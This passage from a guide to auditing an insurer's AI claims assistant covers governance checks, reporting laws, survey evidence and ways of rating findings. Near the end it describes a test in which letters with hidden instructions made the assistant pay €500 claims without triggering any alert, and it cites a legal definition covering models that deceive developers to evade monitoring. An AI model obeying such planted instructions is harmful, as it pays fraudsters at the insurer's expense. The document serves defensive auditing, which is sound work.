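| 65 | An engineer has corrected a policy document and wants to restart | Ask for test results and find the person who can approve | Claims are piling up, and nobody has agreed what counts as ready |

The assessor records when the group makes each decision and compares the times with the plan. If the payment tool stays on until minute 38, the group took 28 minutes to act on the news from finance, and the notes should show what it was waiting for. The news at minute 40 is particularly revealing because the old overpayment happened before the provider changed the model. The new model can't have caused it, and the insurer is about to delete the conversation that might show what did.

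Exercises make an organisation look better prepared than it is, because everyone is awake, in one room and expecting trouble. The telephone calls on Saturday and the test of the switch help to correct for this. The assessor should also ask for the list of improvements from the previous exercise and check whether a few of them were made. For example, if last year's group asked for an out-of-hours number at the provider, the plan should now list that number instead of the salesperson's.

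### Legal deadlines for reporting

The insurer's deadlines for telling regulators and customers about an incident come from data protection law, insurance law and its contracts. The assessor asks for a list of these deadlines, with a person responsible for each. Developers of the most powerful AI models have further deadlines under two US state laws.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both laws, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

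The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. All frontier developers have a duty to report, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so. California uses the same thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the California Legislature's text also provides a reporting channel for all frontier developers. The insurer rents its model, so neither law requires it to report the overpayments.

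New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unlike most incidents in the definition, this one does not have to involve death, injury or enormous damage, so there may be no victim to draw attention to it. An assessor should check that the developer's monitoring staff know to report it.

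The assessor also checks when the developer starts counting the time it has to report an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If an engineer has those facts at 9 a.m. on Monday and a committee confirms the incident on Wednesday afternoon, a cautious developer would count from Monday and report by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

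## Checking who is responsible and how risk is decided

The overpayments can continue despite a working off switch if the head of claims is on a flight and the deputy isn't sure who may use the switch. The assessor therefore also checks who is responsible for the claims assistant, which rules apply to it and how the insurer decides which risks to take.

Almost any organisation can produce documents on these subjects, so the assessor looks for evidence that governance has affected real decisions, such as a postponed launch or a rejected purchase. For each mechanism, the assessor reads the document that sets it up, finds a record of its use and asks a question that is hard to answer from the document alone.

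| Mechanism | Document | Record of its use | Interview question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Role description or register entry | A decision by the owner that others carried out | What could you switch off today without asking anyone? |
| AI inventory | Register of AI systems | Dated additions, corrections and removals | Which AI tool did your team start using most recently? |
| Policy | Rules on using AI | Exceptions granted and breaches dealt with | A customer writes in Polish. What may you use to translate the letter? |
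| Risk and impact assessment | Assessment of the system | A change that the team made before launch as a result | What did you change because of the assessment? |
| Risk acceptance | Signed acceptance with a limit and an expiry date | A renewal, or a refusal to renew | Which accepted risk expires next? |
| Supplier terms | Signed contract | Notices of model changes, and audit reports with the insurer's comments | How did you learn about the last model change? |
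| Training | Course for each role | Completion dates and test results | How would you check this payment before approving it? |
| Reports to senior management | Regular report on AI | Minutes with a decision and a deadline | How much could the assistant lose in a month? |

### An owner with authority

Suppose the register names the insurer's chief information officer (CIO) as the assistant's owner. The assessor asks the CIO what they could switch off, then asks the finance department who can lower the €500 payment limit. If only the finance director can, and the CIO has never discussed the limit with finance, the named owner has no authority over the assistant's most important control.

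Schellman, a US audit and certification firm, surveyed 525 professionals involved with AI at large American companies (Schellman, 2026). The CIO or head of IT was ultimately accountable for AI risks at 37% of their organisations and primarily responsible for buying AI at 42%. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) warns that risk assessments become harder to trust when one person both decides to adopt AI and carries the liability. At the insurer, the head of claims would probably be a better owner, because wrong payments come out of the claims budget. A committee would be worse than either, since each member can assume another will act.

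### Comparing the inventory with other records

An AI inventory lists the AI systems an organisation runs or uses, with their owners and purposes. If a system is missing from it, the insurer will probably never assess its risks or train anyone to use it. Public bodies have trouble with inventories too, as a published finding about the US Department of Agriculture shows.

OWASP's *General controls*, part of a free guide called the AI Exchange, suggests surveying staff to build the first inventory. That is a sensible start, but people may leave out tools they suspect they shouldn't be using. Such tools are known as shadow AI, meaning AI that people in an organisation use without its approval or knowledge. The assessor can find some of them in records that other departments keep for their own reasons:

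- Purchase records, including expense claims, contain the tools that somebody paid for.
- Sign-in records contain the services that staff enter with a company account.
- Network records contain connections to known AI services, including free ones.

The assessor has to merge the three lists carefully, because one tool may appear under a reseller's name on an invoice and under a web address in the network log. AI features that a supplier has added to existing software may not appear on any of the lists, so the assessor also checks the settings of the insurer's main software packages.

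Suppose the register lists 14 systems, the other records reveal 23 in use, and 12 systems appear in both.

In use but unregistered: 23 − 12 = 11

Registered, with no matching use: 14 − 12 = 2

Coverage: 12 / 23 ≈ 52%

Of the register's 14 entries, 12 (86%) match a system in use. This percentage measures only how accurate the entries are, so a register with a single correct entry would score 100% even if it left out every other system.

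The two unmatched entries may be systems that the insurer has retired. If both are still running, the records include only 12 of the 14 registered systems. If the same share of unregistered systems is missing from the records, there would be about 27 systems in use (23 ÷ (12/14)), including about two that are in neither the register nor the records. Unregistered systems are probably harder to find than registered ones, so the real number could be higher.

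The 11 unregistered systems also carry different risks. Nine might be spelling and translation aids. Another transcribes phone calls with injured customers, and the last is an agent a claims handler built to sort incoming mail. The insurer should deal with the transcription service and the agent first. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that an organisation's deployment policy covers internal bots and tools that staff build without writing code, which would probably include the handler's agent.

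Blocking every unregistered tool could make the next inventory less accurate. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) quotes Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute warning that telling people not to use AI leads them to hide their use of it. In a survey of 600 executives by the software company Veeam, 95% reported shadow AI but only 25% offered an approved alternative, according to Techzine's *Gap between AI adoption and governance*. If handlers use a free translation site because the insurer provides nothing better, providing an approved translation tool will probably help more than banning the site.

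### Policies and training

The insurer may have an old policy against sending customer data to outside companies, but a claims handler might not realise it covers pasting a letter into a free chatbot. The assessor can give five handlers the case of the Polish letter and compare their answers with the policy and with each other.

When managers enforce a policy, they usually record some exceptions and breaches. If the insurer recorded none in the past year but has 11 unregistered tools, enforcement is probably weak. Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026) reports that 28% of organisations with a formal acceptable-use policy handle violations informally, case by case. Informal handling may work in a small office, but it makes it hard to tell whether managers treat people consistently.

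Completion rates can make training look better than it is. Suppose 30 of the 34 claims handlers have finished the course on the assistant's typical mistakes. The other four, 12% of the handlers, are temporary staff who joined for the summer and approved a quarter of the large payments. The assessor should therefore compare the training dates with the approval records. How handlers deal with the false claims planted in the approval queue is also better evidence of what they have learned than an attendance list.

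### Deciding which risks to take

A risk assessment covers what could go wrong for the insurer, while an impact assessment covers how the system affects people. For example, the assistant might refuse valid claims more often when customers write in a second language. That could save the insurer money, so an assessment of financial risk alone might miss it.

The assessor can use OWASP's list of questions for an impact analysis to check whether the insurer's assessment left anything out. The questions include whether the problem needs AI, whether the organisation is allowed to use the data for this purpose and whether it can contain unwanted behaviour. As with the authorisation decision, the assessor checks that the assessment came before launch and describes the system now in use. The assessment probably had little influence if the insurer announced the launch date before it began and the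 team changed nothing in response.

Some risks will remain, and someone has to decide whether the insurer can tolerate them. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, to leave a known risk in place. It should describe the risk, state the largest loss that person is accepting, and include an expiry date. Without an expiry date, an acceptance meant for a two-month pilot could remain in force for years.

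Suppose the head of claims may accept expected losses of up to €50,000 a year. In February they accept, for 12 months, the risk that six fraudulent payments a month will get through:

6 × 12 × €500 = €36,000 a year

In June the finance department raises the payment limit to €800:

6 × 12 × €800 = €57,600 a year

The acceptance hasn't expired, but the risk now exceeds what the head of claims had authority to accept. So the record should also list changes that end the acceptance early, such as a new payment limit.

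The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check for a formal acceptance process when an organisation puts off fixing a finding. The assessor can list every finding past its deadline and check whether each has a current acceptance.

### Supplier terms and reports to the board

The contract with the model provider should state whether the provider may keep customers' letters or train models on them, how much notice it gives of model changes, and what audit evidence it will share. The assessor reads the signed contract and checks that it covers the account the application uses, because a developer who set up the application with a personal account may have agreed to different terms.

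The assessor then checks whether the insurer uses its rights. If a new model identifier appeared in the logs on 14 July, the insurer should have a notice from the provider dated around then. If it doesn't, the provider may have failed to send one, or may have sent it to someone who has left the insurer.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends that customers read the provider's audit reports for gaps that matter to their own use and raise any concerns. Customers should also track whether the provider fixes critical findings. An email asking the provider about a weakness is much better evidence that a customer has done this than a saved copy of a report nobody has read.

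Many supplier reviews may be superficial. Bromiley reports that 69% of organisations in the SANS survey assess third parties' AI risks, but 47% of the same group trust vendors to manage those risks without auditing them. Bromiley infers that the assessments must be form-filling. Some could be, but an organisation might also sensibly audit its most important suppliers and trust the rest.

To check reporting to senior management, the assessor can see whether one unfavourable result reached the board. In the monitoring exercise, the insurer's staff handled only 35% of the planted events within an hour. If the board's paper instead reports that the system logged 95% of them, the directors have an accurate figure but don't know that most of the events weren't handled within an hour. If the directors did receive the 35% figure, the minutes should record what they decided.

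Only 54% of Schellman's respondents said their organisation regularly reports on AI governance to the board or executive leadership. Reports can also have no effect. One respondent to the SANS survey said their role was to "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 combines most of these mechanisms in a management system, the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation manages its use of AI. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has clauses on policy, responsibilities, risk assessment, impact assessment, competence, internal audit and management review. It leaves the details of management processes largely to the organisation.

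According to RiskProfs, an annex to ISO 42001 lists 38 reference controls, and an organisation selects the ones that fit its risks, justifies any exclusions and records its choices in a "statement of applicability". Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* explains that organisations can also design their own controls.

According to DQS, which sells such audits, the insurer must pass a two-stage independent audit to become certified, and the certification body then returns periodically to check that the system still conforms. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) sets rules for the certification bodies. They may not advise their certification clients on managing AI or carry out those clients' internal audits. The certification audit cannot go ahead if the auditors need confidential records to do it adequately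 and those records are unavailable.

A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the insurer has a working management system, but it provides little information about the claims assistant. The insurer may have limited the system's scope to one department, in which case "top management" in the standard means the people who run that department. Even if the assistant is in scope, the auditors don't attack it. The rules require the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise product labelling, so the insurer can't use it to label the assistant as certified.

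A customer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability. The certificate must give the version of the statement it is based on, so the customer can check that it has the right one. If the insurer has excluded the controls on suppliers, for example, the statement should explain why.

CEN, a European standards body, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026, but this does not make a certified insurer compliant with the EU AI Act. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the standard focuses on organisational practices, whereas the Act concerns the development and deployment of individual systems.

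The OWASP AI Exchange has a much shorter equivalent, a control called "AI program". It consists of keeping an inventory, analysing impacts, assigning responsibilities, managing AI risks, training people and organising compliance. OWASP considers that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers this control, but notes that the standard doesn't explain engineering tasks such as tracking model versions and continuously validating models. For those tasks, OWASP recommends ISO/IEC 5338.

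For an assessor, OWASP's most useful addition is that technical settings should reflect the limits in governance documents, including any ban on autonomous actions.

### What governance surveys can show

Several surveys from 2026 try to measure how well organisations govern AI. Besides SANS and Schellman, they include Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), a survey by the accounting firm EY (2026) and a poll by ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and related professions. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises EY's figures. The table puts exact question wording in quotation marks and paraphrases the other questions.

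| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS | 14 technology and security companies | 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders | "How would you describe your organization's current approach to AI risk management?" | 36% of practitioners and 50% of leaders report a formal programme |
| Schellman | Schellman, which sells AI audits | 525 US professionals at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue | Could your organisation pass an AI compliance audit today? How mature is its governance programme? | 74% could pass, and 27% are fully mature |
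| Grant Thornton | Grant Thornton, which sells AI audits and advice | 950 business leaders in 10 industries | How confident are you of passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days? | 78% lack strong confidence |
| EY | EY, which sells assurance | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | Do you have a formal AI governance policy? Can you detect unauthorised agents? | 98% have a policy, and 26% cannot detect such agents |
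| ISACA | ISACA | Over 3,400 professionals in audit, security and related fields | Does your organisation have a formal AI policy? | 38% do |

Schellman announced its survey results in July under a headline saying that 74% of enterprises call themselves audit-ready but "Only 27% Actually Are". The survey doesn't support the second claim, because nobody audited the companies. The 27% are respondents who described their own programme as fully mature, and a company could pass an audit without meeting that description.

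Schellman's figures on governance policies are better evidence of overconfidence. Although 74% of respondents expected to pass an audit, only 57% reported a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% expected to pass without reporting one. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, so auditors using that standard would quickly notice if one were missing.

In Grant Thornton's *Insurance insights* (2026), 24% of the 100 insurance executives surveyed were very confident of passing a review with centralised evidence. Scattered evidence may explain the low figure, as 68% said that their AI controls exist but the evidence is spread across teams and tools. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Schellman's because the surveys asked about different levels of confidence, and a respondent could believe that their company would pass without being very confident.

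Wording may also explain much of the difference between two results on accountability. Schellman found that 54% of organisations testing or using agents had assigned clear roles and accountability for the agents' decisions. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, only 5% said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole AI lifecycle, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). EY's and ISACA's results on formal policies (98% and 38%) probably differ partly because EY surveyed only very large companies.

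Bromiley describes the gap of 14 percentage points between leaders and practitioners in the SANS survey as a real difference in perception, since both groups answered the same question. It may well be real, but the sample of leaders is small. Even if both groups were random samples, the 95% range for the difference would be:

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/57 + 0.36 × 0.64/536) ≈ 0.14 ± 0.136

The gap could therefore be anything from almost zero to about 28 points. The two groups may also work for different organisations, and the leaders' organisations may simply be better run.

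Surveys like these are good evidence of what people believe about their organisations, and repeated questions can show trends. The share of SANS practitioners reporting a formal programme was 35% in 2025 and 36% in 2026, although the share of security teams with a governance role rose from 68% to 76%. Admissions of weakness are more credible than claims of success because respondents have less reason to invent them. Neely reports that 47% of respondents in EY's survey admitted bypassing governance at some point to meet a deadline.

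But respondents can't report AI tools they don't know about, and their answers can't establish whether a control works. The surveys' sponsors also tend to sell a remedy for the problem they report. The insurer's board would learn more from its own inventory check than from any of these percentages.

### The paperwork objection

Governance reviews that check only documents reward paperwork. An insurer can buy policy templates and have a language model fill them in over a weekend, and may then do better than a careful small team that settles everything in conversation. Such a review would also have missed the first insurer's unread August payments.

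The assessor can answer much of the objection by testing operating records, which people create in the course of their work. These records are harder to fake than a policy because several departments hold them. Someone who backdated a risk acceptance would also have to make it agree with old emails and payment settings. The inventory check works in the same way because it uses invoices and sign-in records, which nobody creates for an assessment.

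Operating records still need interpretation. Suppose the insurer's AI committee approved all 31 proposals it considered last year without conditions. The committee may approve whatever it receives, or staff may have withdrawn the weak proposals before they reached it. To find out, the assessor asks for withdrawn proposals and the emails about them. If six teams dropped or redesigned a project after the committee's secretary raised a problem, the committee probably has some influence.

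Neely suggests asking when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. In EY's survey, 92% of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance found problems, and the reviews changed decisions. EY has a stake in that result, but the question is still a good one for the insurer to ask.

The assessor can treat the small team fairly by accepting a dated chat message in place of a formal record and relying more on interviews and tests. Operating records also can't show whether a decision was wise. The assessor can report that the head of claims is carrying a risk of €57,600 with authority for only €50,000, but the board has to judge whether €50,000 was a sensible limit.

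## Writing and rating a finding

By the end of the tests and interviews, the assessor may have dozens of observations about the claims assistant. Some concern software, such as a hostile letter that produced a payment, and others concern people, such as a risk that nobody accepted. The assessor has to write up each one so that the insurer can check it, decide how urgent it is and fix it.

### The parts of a finding

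US government auditors build a finding from four parts, which GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* defines. The criterion is what should be true, and the condition is what the auditors found. The cause is the reason the two differ, and the effect is the actual or possible consequence of that difference. Auditors develop each part only as far as the audit's objectives require. The latest revision of the rules, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), covers performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

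The cause is usually the hardest part to establish, and the remedy depends on it. GAO lists poorly designed policies, inconsistent or incorrect implementation, and factors outside managers' control as common causes. For example, some of the insurer's change records lacked an approval or a test result. If the form has no field for test results, the insurer should add one. If the field exists and editors skip it, the software should block the release of a change until they fill it in. "Human error" is rarely a good enough cause, because it doesn't explain why nobody caught the error.

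The finding also needs evidence. Under GAO's *Requirements* for evidence, auditors must consider whether computer-processed information is complete and accurate, even when they extracted it themselves. This is one reason to compare the assistant's payment log with the bank ledger.

Finally, the finding needs a recommendation, a date and an owner with the authority to make the change. Assessors should phone in urgent findings, such as an attack that pays out money, rather than wait for the report. GAO notes that early communication lets managers correct a problem before it happens again.

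### What penetration testers write instead

A checklist from Synopsys, a software company, calls for each penetration test finding to include a description, the affected addresses and user roles, evidence, steps to reproduce the attack, likelihood, impact and a fix. For a hostile letter, the tester would attach the letter, the model identifier and the prompt version, and state how many attempts succeeded, so that a developer could start work on it right away.

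The checklist has no place for a criterion, an underlying cause or a deadline. A tester may not know why the insurer lets software pay claims, or how much the insurer can afford to lose. Version 4.1 of OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing web applications, advises testers to explain in the executive summary that they don't know the business consequences of an attack, and that their severity ratings are an input to the client's risk management.

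Audit findings, by contrast, tend to leave out how to reproduce the problem. "The assistant may make unauthorised payments" could have a criterion, a cause and an owner and still be useless to a developer who can't reproduce the payment. For an AI system, the assessor should combine the two forms. The report will then contain a working attack, so the assessor should encrypt the report, as version 4.2 of OWASP's *WSTG* advises.

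### Why severity scores are hard to compare

Severity usually decides how soon someone must fix a problem. For software, the usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, up to 6.9 Medium, and up to 8.9 High, while higher scores are Critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The database scores only a vulnerability's innate characteristics and leaves each organisation to adjust the score for its own circumstances.

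The score comes from a short coded description of the vulnerability. A tester might describe the hostile letter as a simple attack over the internet that requires an ordinary customer account but no help from other users. The tester might also record a small loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker alters something. That description scores 5.3, or Medium. It doesn't include a success rate, so the score would be the same whether the letter worked on 6% of attempts or 40%.

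OWASP gives the same description, and therefore the same score of 5.3, to a system of agents whose logs are missing or wrong, because it treats incomplete logs as a small loss of integrity. An alert that never fires is harder to score this way, because the logs may be complete and correct. A missing owner can't be scored this way at all. According to NVD, a vulnerability has to affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the lack of an owner gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

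CVSS also fits some attacks on AI poorly. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) found that version 3.1 has no direct way to represent an attacker who runs up costs by flooding a model with prompts, or an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls. Assessors have to approximate, and quite different attacks end up with similar scores. The paper describes version 4.0 as better suited to LLM-based systems.

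Even version 4.0 can produce surprisingly low scores. *SkillVetBench* (2026) applied it to skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Skills that exposed data averaged 1.84 and those with supply chain problems averaged 2.30, although a language model judge rated both kinds as suspicious. This is a reason to read low-scoring findings about agents before putting them at the bottom of the list, though it doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. Scores can also go out of date. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for ranking AI risks, cites research suggesting that vulnerabilities in AI systems change as the systems drift, so the assessor should record the date and model version beside each score.

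### Matrices, maturity levels and pass or fail

A likelihood-by-impact matrix can rate any kind of finding because the assessor supplies both values, but those values may be little more than guesses. For example, an assessor who knows that a hostile letter works 6% of the time still doesn't know how often anyone will send one.

Matrices can also give a lower-scoring finding a higher label. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's likelihood-and-impact method, and the OWASP ratings were mostly higher. Under OWASP's method, one threat scored 33.06 and was labeled Medium, while another scored 24.37 and was labeled High. This is probably because the score is likelihood multiplied by impact, while the label comes from a grid that combines their levels. OWASP's method rates both on a scale from 0 to 9, where 3 to just under 6 is medium and 6 or above is high.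 For example, two values of 5.75 multiply to 33.06, but both are medium, so the label is Medium. Values of 6.5 and 3.75 multiply to 24.38, but the first is high, which makes the label High.

Maturity levels rate how well developed a control is. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) sets four levels for detecting abuse: no detection (0), a simple threshold alarm (1), a combination of several signals (2), and automatic handling or isolation (3). A scale like this suits monitoring well because the assessor can use it without an exploit. But an assistant that pays claims and one that suggests recipes both score 0 if they have no abuse detection, so the assessor has to describe the consequences separately.

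A pass-or-fail rating is simpler than a numerical score. Under NIST's guide to assessing controls, as summarised in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, the assessor breaks each control into statements and judges each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Two assessors are more likely to agree on this judgement than on a number, and it works for governance gaps, such as a missing owner, as well as for software flaws. However, it doesn't help the insurer decide which of 30 failures to fix first.

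### A score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), at version 0.8, starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, such as whether the agent acts without human approval and how powerful its tools are. *T* reflects whether an exploit exists and defaults to 0.97. *M* is 1 if the defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong.

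The claims assistant might score 1 each for paying without approval, for taking instructions in ordinary language and for its unpredictability. It might score 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its partial records and its memory within a conversation, and 0 on the other three factors. That makes *F* equal to 5:

(5.3 + 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97) × 1 ≈ 7.6

The hostile letter's rating has risen from Medium to High. But if the assessor counts the €500 limit as a partial defence, *M* becomes 0.83 and the score falls to 6.3, which is Medium. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak defences unless they can demonstrate effective ones, so the report should state which value of *M* the assessor used and why.

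AIVSS may not separate serious findings well. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores in all four bands, from Low to Critical, but under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP also advises against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band, so the ten examples would have only two ranks. All ten assume weak defences, though, and scores for real systems would probably vary more.

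OWASP's advice on remedies may be more useful than its score. In one example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals, and the assistant's powers raise the score from 2.1 to 7.1. When most of the score comes from an agent's powers, as it does here, OWASP recommends restricting those powers before working on the underlying flaw.

The methods give very different results for three problems with the claims assistant:

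| Method | Hidden text triggers a payment | No alert follows | Nobody accepted the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 5.3, Medium | No natural score | No score |
| Likelihood and impact | Depends on how often people try it | Depends on how often attacks work | Depends on what a decision would have changed |
| Maturity, 0 to 3 | Doesn't apply to a flaw | Perhaps 1, for a simple alarm | Perhaps 1, for a process that staff can bypass |
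| Pass or fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 7.6, High | No natural score | No score |

An assessor could reasonably keep the CVSS or AIVSS score in the technical details and rank all findings on a single scale that the insurer already uses, such as expected loss.

### Replacing judgement with rules

Two assessors can rate the same evidence differently. Huang and colleagues try to prevent this with fixed rules based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and their countermeasures.

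An assessor first checks named files for evidence of each control and scores it from 0 to 3. Software then works out the strength of each countermeasure. If a countermeasure needs several controls, the weakest one sets its strength, and if any of several controls would do, the strongest one counts. Finally, the software rates how feasible each attack technique is:

- 3 if any core countermeasure is missing
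- 2 if every core countermeasure exists but one is at level 1, or if an optional one is missing
- 1 if every core countermeasure is at level 2 or above but some weakness remains
- 0 if every core countermeasure is at level 3 and every optional one is at least at level 2

Suppose access control and a request limit are both core countermeasures against copying a model through its API. A system with perfect access control but no request limit gets a feasibility of 3. Averaging the two controls would have given a reassuring middle score.

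The researchers used a solver, software that searches for counterexamples, to check that the rules always produce an answer and that a stronger control never makes an attack look easier. The solver found no counterexample in 302 checks. The rules are therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that they match what attackers can do.

Huang and colleagues tested the framework on five open-source projects. Public code repositories contain little evidence about an organisation, so the researchers scored only 15 of their 62 controls, which were enough to rate 54 techniques. They set the impact of every technique at 2 out of 3, because a repository doesn't show how people use the software. A project's total is the sum of feasibility times impact across the techniques, with a maximum of 324. They then recalculated the results as if eight of the controls, or seven where one didn't apply, were at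 full strength.

| Project | Total before | Total after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | Techniques at feasibility 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The solver had already ruled out any increase in the totals, so only the size of the changes is informative. The worst case didn't improve for any project, because each still had techniques at feasibility 3. KServe's total fell by 7%, but all 19 of its easiest attacks remained.

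The researchers also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding automatic code scanning and a list of software components. In each copy, the feasibility rating of one technique out of 54 fell from 1 to 0. That would lower each total by only 2 points, to 196 and 230.

The framework deliberately doesn't estimate probabilities. A feasibility of 3 means that the observed controls leave a technique open, regardless of how often anyone might try it. This is sensible, since a code repository contains no data on how often attacks happen. But an insurer deciding whether to accept a loss of €50,000 a year would need an estimate from another source.

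The rules still leave some room for judgement. A second assessor rescored two of the projects, matching the first assessor exactly on 18 of 30 scores (60%) and coming within one level on 29. Huang and colleagues think these small differences are unlikely to affect the results much. That may be optimistic, because 7 of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control deserved a 0, and a single 0 on an essential control can push a technique to feasibility 3. The results also depend on the choice of rules. When the researchers treated every control as essential, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements.

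An assessor at the insurer could use two of these ideas without the software, by deciding in advance which records justify which rating and by letting the weakest essential control determine the result.

### One payment, three findings

With the insurer's permission, the assessor sends the live assistant 50 dummy claims. Each has an attached letter with the same hidden instruction to treat the claim as approved and pay €500 into an account that the insurer controls. The assistant pays 3 of the 50 claims, or 6%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 2% to 16%.

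None of the three payments raises an alert in the following two weeks. The assessor also finds that nobody accepted the risk of automatic payments, because the developers added the payment tool after the risk committee gave its approval on 3 March.

The assessor estimates the loss by supposing that a fraudster sends 100 such letters a month. About 6 would work, costing €3,000 a month, but the interval runs from 2 to 16 payments, or €1,000 to €8,000. The insurer rates findings by the upper end of the estimated yearly loss. A loss under €5,000 is rated Low, one up to €50,000 is Medium, and anything higher is High.

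Three specialists working separately might write this:

| Part | Hidden text triggers payments | No alert | No risk decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Payment policy: pay only approved claims | Monitoring policy: alert analysts to any attempt to manipulate the assistant | Risk policy: someone with authority accepts the risk before a system makes payments |
| Condition | 3 of 50 letters produced a payment | None of the 3 payments raised an alert | The only approval covers answering questions |
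| Cause | The payment service relies on the assistant to know whether a claim is approved | The detector reads chat messages but not attached letters | The developers didn't return to the committee |
| Effect | Up to €8,000, if someone notices within a month | About €1,000 a year, if attacks rarely work | No direct loss |
| Rating | Medium | Low | Low |
| Recommendation | Filter out hidden instructions | Scan attached letters | Have the head of claims sign an acceptance |
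| Owner | Lead developer | Head of monitoring | Head of claims |
| Deadline | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days |

The ratings depend on assumptions that the other specialists have disproved, although each row looks reasonable by itself. The penetration tester assumed that someone would notice the payments within a month, and the monitoring specialist assumed that attacks rarely work. The attack works and nobody notices, so it could continue until finance reconciles the accounts at the end of the year. The loss would then be €12,000 to €96,000, which makes the rating High.

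### The same evidence as one finding

Before combining the findings, the assessor needs evidence that they share a cause. GAO notes that a weakness in an organisation's controls may be the root cause of a finding, but the fact that all three problems involve the same assistant is not enough evidence that such a weakness caused them.

The risk committee reviewed the email tool in March and asked for a limit on recipients and an alert for unusual messages, and the insurer has both. The committee never reviewed the payment tool, which has neither an independent check on approval nor an alert that works for letters. This one comparison supports the explanation but isn't conclusive. The developers also confirm in interviews that nobody asked them to consider hostile letters.

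The combined finding has a technical cause as well as an organisational one. The missing review doesn't explain why the model follows instructions in hidden text, because language models sometimes do this regardless of what a committee decides.

| Part | Combined finding |
|---|---|
| Title | Hostile letters can trigger payments that nobody would notice |
| Criterion | The insurer's payment, monitoring and risk policies, as quoted in the three separate findings |
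| Condition | 3 of 50 dummy claims with a hidden instruction produced a €500 payment (6%, 95% interval about 2% to 16%). No alert followed within two weeks. Nobody has accepted the risk of automatic payments. |
| Cause | The model sometimes obeys text in letters, and the payment service doesn't check approval independently. The change procedure let developers add the payment tool without a new risk review, so nobody asked for that check or for a suitable alert. |
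| Effect | At 100 hostile letters a month, a loss of about €12,000 to €96,000 before the yearly reconciliation |
| Evidence | The letters and all 50 results, the model identifier and prompt version, the bank ledger, the alert queue, the committee's minutes of 3 March, the change record from May and interview notes |
| Rating | High |
| Recommendation | Today: send every claim with an attached letter to a handler. Within 30 days: make the payment service check for an approval that the assistant cannot create, add an alert for hostile letters, and require a risk review for every new tool. Then repeat the test and decide whether to resume automatic payments. |
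| Owner | Head of claims, with the finance director responsible for the payment service |
| Deadline | 30 days, with a progress check after 10 |

If the three findings were written separately, the developer could add a filter, the monitoring team could scan letters and the head of claims could sign a form. The insurer would then close all three findings, but the developers could still add a tool without asking anyone, even one that changes customers' bank details. The combined finding requires a change to the procedure that allows this.

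It also changes who has to decide. The head of claims may accept losses of up to €50,000 a year, and the estimate goes up to €96,000. Unless the repairs bring the possible loss within that limit, someone more senior has to decide whether to accept it.

The High rating depends partly on the insurer's rule of using the upper end of the estimate. At the central estimate of €36,000, the finding would be Medium. The figure of 100 letters is also an assumption, and a fraudster who improved the wording might succeed more often than the assessor did. The report should state these assumptions next to the rating so that the insurer can change them.

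### Counting each problem once

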